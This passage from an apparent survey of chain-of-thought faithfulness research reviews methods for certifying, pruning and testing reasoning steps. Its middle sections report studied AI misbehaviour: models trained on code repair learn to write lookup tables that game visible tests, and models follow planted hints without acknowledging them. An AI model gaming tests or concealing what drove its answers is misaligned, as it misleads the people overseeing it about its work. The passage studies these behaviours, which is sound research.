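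The probability is an average over problems. If four problems in five are easy, a filter could be right on 99 per cent of the easy ones and only 54 per cent of the hard ones and still reach 90 per cent overall. A user with a hard problem would then get far less protection than the overall rate. ARES's certificate, by contrast, applies to the individual chain the user is reading, but it covers only that chain's score.

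Exchangeability also fails easily. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) tested filters that treat claims separately, calibrating them on claims written by GPT-4 and applying them to text from Qwen3-4B. Factuality could fall below the target, especially when the target was high. Factuality dropped less with some scoring methods, but only because they deleted many more claims. Switching to a new model therefore calls for new annotations, even if the questions stay the same.

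According to *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026), if a model's error rate is far above the permitted rate, any method that makes no assumptions about the data has to withhold most answers.

### Keeping a prefix, or only the answer

Drawing the graph is a weak point of the method, since GPT-4o struggled with long answers with many claims. *Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes* (2026) avoids graphs by keeping only an unbroken run of steps from the beginning. If a whole chain is coherent, so is every initial part of it, because no step relies on a later one. This method calibrates where to stop so that the kept steps contain an annotated mistake with at most the permitted probability. Mistaken chains often contain several correct steps before the first error, and the method can keep these. However, it would discard step 4 of the baker's chain, which the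 graph-based method would keep.

*Conformalized Safe Feasible Sets in Uncertain Decision Systems* (2026) keeps the graph from Rubin-Toles and colleagues but has a second language model score each claim, given the problem, the claims and their dependencies.

*Pause and Reflect* (Gu, Partovi Nia and colleagues, 2026) calibrates only the final answer. Its system samples several chains for a question, combines their answers in a weighted vote, and declines to answer if the result is too uncertain. The guarantee limits the share of all questions that the system answers incorrectly. On school mathematics problems, it answered more than 95 per cent and got 90.1 per cent of those right, compared with 82.3 per cent for a simple majority vote. This may be the most useful of these guarantees for someone who only needs the answer, but a correct answer can come with a faulty chain.

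### A valid chain that did not produce the answer

Like VeriCoT, these methods do not test whether the model used the chain to reach its answer. Suppose a language model has learned to reply "the alarm sounds" to every question about the four-switch alarm. Asked about the case where all four switches are on, it writes, "a and b are on. c is a veto, but d is on and cancels it. So the alarm sounds." Every step follows from the rule and the switch positions. A good entailment model would score each step close to 1, and a well-calibrated filter need not delete any of them.

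Suppose a second model writes the same words but does work out its answer from them. ARES would return the same scores for both models, apart from sampling error, because it receives the same claims and never runs the model that wrote them. A larger sample or a better entailment model therefore could not distinguish the two. The analogy with features fails here because Jin and colleagues hide a patch and then run the classifier whose prediction they are explaining, whereas ARES drops a claim and has the entailment model judge the remaining text. ARES does not test whether the original model would have changed its answer.

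Rubin-Toles and colleagues compute their risk scores by querying GPT-4, which also wrote the answers. The scores measure whether GPT-4 would make the same claim again. A model might write the same valid argument every time, which would give each claim a low risk even if the claim were not a cause of the answer.

A low score does not show that a chain is unfaithful either. If a model makes a mistake, as with the miscalculated triangle, a chain that accurately records the mistake should score low.

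Only an intervention can distinguish the two alarm models. Turning d off in the question makes the veto take effect, so the alarm should be silent. The second model, reasoning correctly from its text, would answer that it is. The first would still answer that the alarm sounds, and its chain for the original question would keep its near-perfect score.

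## Which reasoning steps are sufficient, necessary or superfluous

One can test whether a model used its chain of thought by changing the chain and running the model again. These experiments can also identify steps that the answer does not need, so they are the closest thing to a minimality test for reasoning.

### Cutting, corrupting and rewording a chain

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) proposed four such tests in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They applied the tests to a 175-billion-parameter language model on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The model's chains of thought on these questions averaged four sentences.

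| Change to the chain | What it tests for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cut it off and ask for the answer | An answer that was settled early | Varies greatly between tasks |
| Insert a mistake and let the model continue | The same | Nearly the same ranking of tasks |
| Reword the beginning | Information hidden in the wording | Accuracy hardly changes |
| Replace the chain with dots | A benefit from extra computation alone | No gain in accuracy |

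The chain changed the answer more than 60 per cent of the time for algebra problems, but less than 10 per cent for three sets of school science questions. A smaller model with 13 billion parameters depended on its chain more often than the large one on seven of the eight tasks, probably because the large model could answer more of the questions without a chain.

On all eight tasks, inserting a mistake had a larger measured effect than cutting the chain off. After a cut, the model can still work from the question, whereas a false statement gives it a reason to choose another answer. So the result depends on what replaces the missing step, just as a feature's importance depends on the baseline value. Some of the difference may also be chance, because the model writes a new continuation after the mistake, which can end differently even if no mistake is inserted.

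Lanham and colleagues intend each of their four tests to rule out one kind of unfaithfulness, and they do not claim that passing all four establishes faithfulness. Failing a test does not disprove faithfulness either, since a model can settle on an answer and then describe its reasons correctly. *On the Impact of Fine-Tuning on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2024) is less cautious and uses the tests to judge individual chains. If replacing everything after some step with filler leaves the answer unchanged, it counts the replaced steps as unfaithful. By that rule, a last sentence that accurately restates the result is unfaithful.

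### Routes through the chain and around it

In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) describe two routes by which a prompt P can influence an answer A. One goes through the chain of thought C, and the other bypasses it. They want the influence to go through the chain, and they state three requirements:

- Sufficiency: H(A | C) is low, where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Someone who knows the chain can predict the answer.
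- Completeness: I(P; A | C) is close to zero. Someone who knows the chain learns nothing more about the answer from the prompt.
- Necessity: altering the chain changes the answer.

The second requirement is the closest to sufficiency for features, because it holds the chain fixed and asks whether anything else still matters.

Jia and colleagues call the three properties logically independent, but perfect sufficiency implies completeness. By definition,

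I(P; A | C) = H(A | C) − H(A | P, C),

and entropy is never negative, so the left side cannot exceed H(A | C). A chain that reads only "The answer is 13" therefore meets the first two requirements. It also meets the third if the model copies whatever number the chain contains. A chain of arguments that a model invents to fit a professor's opinion can meet all three as well, even if it never mentions the professor. Completeness in this sense is much weaker than the disclosure of every critical cause that Barez and colleagues require.

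To measure these properties, Jia and colleagues first have a separate reference model predict the answer from the chain alone, and they compute the entropy of its prediction. They then block the answer's access to either the prompt or the chain inside the original model and measure how far the distribution of answers moves, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. Finally, they compute how sensitive the answer is to small changes in each token, and report the shares of this sensitivity that fall on the prompt and on the chain.

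They checked the measures on two models, using questions where a hint had changed the answer. Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3 per cent. Qwen3-8B scored as more faithful on the entropy and sensitivity measures, but as less faithful on the KL measure of necessity. Redundancy may explain the KL result, because the hinted answer is also in the prompt and a model can still use it after losing access to a chain of thought that openly relied on it.

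With only two models to rank, a measure unrelated to faithfulness would get the order right half the time. The sensitivity shares also depend on length, because they are sums over tokens. If every token mattered equally, and leaving aside the answer's own tokens, a chain of 300 tokens after a prompt of 100 would have a share of 75 per cent, and doubling the chain's length would raise the share to 86 per cent. Jia and colleagues describe the measures as diagnostics, not definitive causal tests.

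### Training models to use the chain

Jia and colleagues also try to make models rely more on their chains of thought. They start from a standard form of reinforcement learning, in which a model writes several responses to each problem and training reinforces those that earn more reward than the rest. They change only how the model learns from these responses and rewards. Their most consistent method, CoT Gradient, lets only the positions in the chain contribute directly to changes in the model's weights. Two other methods block the answer's connections to the prompt, one entirely and the other only for the learning signal. A fourth disturbs the model's internal representation of the prompt, so that relying directly on the prompt becomes less rewarding.

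In one experiment, a small model was trained on arithmetic with hints that were right 75 per cent of the time. Ordinary training made it follow the hints, usually without mentioning them. All four methods raised the rate of mentions, and CoT Gradient also made the model more accurate when the hint was wrong. But any chain that contains the hinted number counts as a mention, so when the hint is right, a chain that correctly works out the answer also counts.

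The second experiment rewarded models when their repaired code passed a set of visible tests. The models learned to write lookup tables of the expected outputs, which passed nearly all the visible tests but only about a third of the hidden ones. After ordinary training, the chains almost never revealed this. With three of the four methods they often did, but only in that the lookup table appeared in the chain before it appeared in the answer. In the published example, the text around the table is still about empty lists and other generic problems. An auditor would gain little from such a chain, because the same table is in the submitted code.

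The third experiment is more convincing. Jia and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems without hints, then tested it on problems with wrong hints. CoT Gradient and ordinary training produced models that followed the hints about equally often. As ordinary training went on, the model became less likely to acknowledge the hints it followed, while with CoT Gradient the rate of explicit acknowledgement stayed stable, which made it easier to notice when the model had been misled.

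### Pruning steps

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, delete steps that a correct answer does not need. They score each step by its probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS), a concept from Judea Pearl's work on causation. It is the probability that the chain leads to the correct answer with the step and fails to do so when another step takes its place. Their algorithm works as follows:

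1. Check that the original chain gives the correct answer, which the researchers must already know.
2. Replace one step with a different one and have a model write several new continuations. The new text must differ in meaning from the original step and what followed it.
3. Have a validation model score each new chain, and subtract the average score from 1 to estimate the PNS.
4. Keep the step if the estimate exceeds a threshold, and otherwise delete it.

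If eight of ten new continuations of the baker's calculation passed and two failed, for example, the replaced step would score 0.2. At a threshold of 0.5 it would go. With Qwen-2.5-72B writing both the chains and the continuations, the results were:

| Problems | Steps | Tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 8.1 → 2.0 | 114 → 27 | 90.0% → 97.0% |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 3.7 → 3.0 | 109 → 90 | 69.7% → 74.5% |
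| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 9.2 → 5.1 | 282 → 169 | 82.6% → 87.4% |
| AIME (competition problems) | 12.5 → 12.3 | 531 → 523 | 16.7% → 23.3% |

The rise in accuracy is puzzling because the algorithm prunes only chains that already give the correct answer. The increase may come from sampling many continuations and checking them against the known answer. Whatever the cause, a user who does not know the answer could not expect these accuracies.

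A better test is whether pruned chains are useful as training examples. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned three small models on 1,229 of them. After this training, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B needed 33 steps instead of 77 on MATH-500, and its accuracy rose from 76.4 to 78.2 per cent. When fine-tuned on the unpruned chains, it needed 55 steps but reached 81.6 per cent, so pruning the training chains seems to have lowered this model's accuracy. For the other two models, training on pruned chains made reasoning shorter and more accurate on the same problems.

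The score has several weaknesses as a measure of necessity. Under the definition, the replacement step should be incorrect, but the model is told to continue solving the problem, so it may write a correct step from a different solution. Yu and colleagues give the example of computing 99² + 99 + 1. A model may first work out that 99² is 9,801 and then add 100. If that first step is replaced, the model can instead multiply 99 by 100 and add 1, which also gives 9,901. The first step then looks unnecessary, although the original answer may well have depended on it.

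The formula in the third step also assumes that the original chain always leads to the correct answer, which the algorithm checks with a single run. If the original chain succeeds 90 per cent of the time and the altered chain 80 per cent, the formula gives a PNS of 0.2, but the true value could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.2. Finally, the printed algorithm tests each step with all the earlier ones still in place, including those it has already marked for deletion. If two steps both state that the baker made 36 rolls, it can delete the first because the model can recompute the number, and the second because the first is still there. The same error occurs when features are tested separately and every one that passes is freed. The accompanying text describes repeated rounds of pruning, which would avoid it.

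### Which sentences change the outcome

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, measure the importance of single sentences by resampling the chain rather than permanently deleting sentences. They studied 20 chains from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, averaging 144 sentences, with one correct and one incorrect chain for each of ten hard mathematics problems. For each sentence, they had the model continue 100 times from just before it and 100 times from just after it. They discarded continuations that began with a sentence similar in meaning to the original, then measured how much the distribution of final answers differed between the two groups.

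Sentences that make a plan or express doubt about an earlier step had larger effects than calculations. When Bogdan and colleagues instead interrupted the model after each sentence and forced it to answer at once, calculations had the largest effects. The two results are consistent if plans largely determine which calculations follow. In their example, the model has to find how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. It first considers 20, since each of the five digits corresponds to four binary ones, but the leading 6 needs only three, so the answer is 19. A decision to check the first estimate could change the final answer, while the arithmetic of the check would follow almost automatically. If the model had to answer immediately, however, only the arithmetic would help.

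Bogdan and colleagues also blocked the model's attention to one sentence at a time and measured the effect on later sentences. These effects had an average correlation of only 0.20 with those measured by resampling, and 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. The researchers consider these correlations substantial because the methods measure partly different kinds of influence. But someone using these scores to find superfluous sentences would get quite different results from the two methods.

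Resampling also underestimates a sentence's importance if the model writes the sentence again later. *Thought Branches* (2025) calls this resilience and measures it by the number of interventions needed to keep an idea from coming back. It then computes a sentence's importance using only continuations in which the sentence's content never appears. This test is stricter, but if the model's reasoning depends on an idea, it will rarely complete a chain without it, so the remaining continuations may be unusual.

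A model may still use an idea internally even if the idea never reappears in the text. In *Measuring Chain of Thought Faithfulness by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, Tutek and colleagues (2025) therefore train the model to forget the content of a step and then ask the question again. They found that forgetting a key step could often change the answer. This is evidence that the model relied on the knowledge in that step, whether or not it relied on the written sentence. The method's weakness is that making the model forget one fact may damage its knowledge of others.

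### Steps that support the answer

*Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (Liu, Zhang and Lei, 2026) combines the meaning of a chain with the model's behaviour. A strong language model first finds a support set for each step, which is a set of earlier steps that together with the question imply it, with none that can be dropped. This is a subset-minimal sufficient subset with claims in place of features, but a language model judges what follows, whereas Bassan and Katz use a verifier.

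Suppose the baker's chain has four steps: (1) she made 36 rolls, (2) 26 are left after the sale, (3) she keeps half, which is 13, and (4) she made three dozen. The support of step 2 is step 1, and the support of the answer is step 3. Neither the answer nor any other step depends on step 4, so it is off-path.

Liu and colleagues then measure how strongly the model's prediction of each step depends on earlier steps. They call this dependence unfaithful when it is on steps outside the support set, and inefficient when it goes into producing off-path steps. For Qwen3-30B on problems from the MATH dataset, about 18 per cent of the dependence was unfaithful and 36 per cent inefficient. Instructing the model to avoid redundant reasoning halved the inefficient share. When they removed all off-path steps and had the model answer again, accuracy changed by at most half a percentage point in eight of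 ten combinations of model and dataset.

To test the unfaithfulness score, researchers secretly gave the model its own earlier answer, said that an expert agreed with it, and told the model not to mention this. The score for the answer rose, as it should, from 3.1 to 5.0 per cent. But the score misses the simplest kind of shortcut because it takes the question as given and counts only dependence on earlier steps. If a model replies "the alarm sounds" whatever it has written, its answer depends on none of the steps, inside or outside the support set, so both parts of the score are zero and their ratio is undefined.

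Fine-tuning for efficiency worked better than fine-tuning for faithfulness. With Qwen3-4B on MATH, the inefficient share was 16.8 per cent after standard fine-tuning and 10.0 per cent after fine-tuning for efficiency. The unfaithful share was 17.3 per cent before any fine-tuning, 19.8 per cent after standard fine-tuning and 19.7 per cent after fine-tuning for faithfulness. The difference between the last two figures is much smaller than the statistical error.

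Off-path steps can also affect the answer. "Let me check that again" supports no later claim, so it would usually be off-path, yet Bogdan and colleagues found that doubts of this kind were among the most influential sentences. The conflict comes from when the step is tested. The doubt is superfluous once the model has written the corrected calculation it prompted, but it may have decided the outcome before then.

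### Asking for the smallest change

One can also ask a model directly what its answer depended on. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne and colleagues (2025) asked models to edit an input so that their own prediction would change, then gave them the edited input. They call such an explanation valid if the prediction changes as intended, and minimal if the edit is no larger than necessary. Models that were free to choose any edit usually produced a valid one that was far from minimal, but when asked for the smallest edit, they usually changed too little to alter the prediction.

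The alarm rule shows both failures. With all four switches on, turning them all off silences the alarm, but so does turning off d alone. Turning off c alone is just as small a change, but the alarm keeps sounding. Turning off all four switches shows a user only that each sufficient subset contains at least one of them, while turning off d alone shows that each contains d.

Unlike most claims about reasoning, these are easy to check, because running the model once shows whether an edit is valid. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose training models to describe their own behaviour accurately. Applied to these claims, the training would have to reward edits for being small as well as valid, because otherwise a model could succeed by rewriting the whole input.

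### Can anyone prove that a chain is minimal?

None of these methods proves minimality. Yu and colleagues estimate each step's score from a few continuations, and Liu and colleagues rely on a language model's judgement of what follows from what. The first difficulty is defining what it means to remove a step. If the researcher keeps the later steps, those steps may refer to something that is no longer there, the textual equivalent of a blacked-out image patch. Lanham and colleagues suspect that a similar problem explains why accuracy fell on some tasks when dots replaced the chain. The later steps may also contain the answer, which makes everything before them look superfluous. If the model rewrites the later steps instead, it can repair the gap, and the missing step again looks superfluous.

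Statistical certificates for single steps are feasible if either rule is fixed in advance. Hoeffding's inequality applies to continuations as it does to masks, so 150 continuations are enough to estimate how often the answer stays the same when one sentence is replaced, to within 0.1 with 90 per cent confidence. Achieving the same accuracy and confidence for all 144 sentences of an average chain from Bogdan and colleagues at once would take 399 continuations per sentence, or about 57,000 in total. Unlike ARES scores, these certificates would come from running the model that wrote the chain.

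Minimality also concerns combinations of steps, and for short chains every combination can be tested. A chain of four sentences has 16 subsets. If the remaining sentences stay unchanged and the model gives its most probable answer, 16 runs show with certainty which subsets preserve the answer and which of those are minimal. A chain of 20 sentences needs about a million runs, and testing every subset of 144 sentences is infeasible. A single pass of deletion works for sufficient subsets of features but not for sentences, because adding a sentence to a subset that preserves the answer can change the answer.

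Such a proof would show how much of the text the model needs to repeat its answer. For the school science questions that Lanham and colleagues used, the minimal chain would usually be empty, because more than 90 per cent of the time the model gave the same answer without any reasoning. The sentences it wrote might still correctly describe how it reached that answer.
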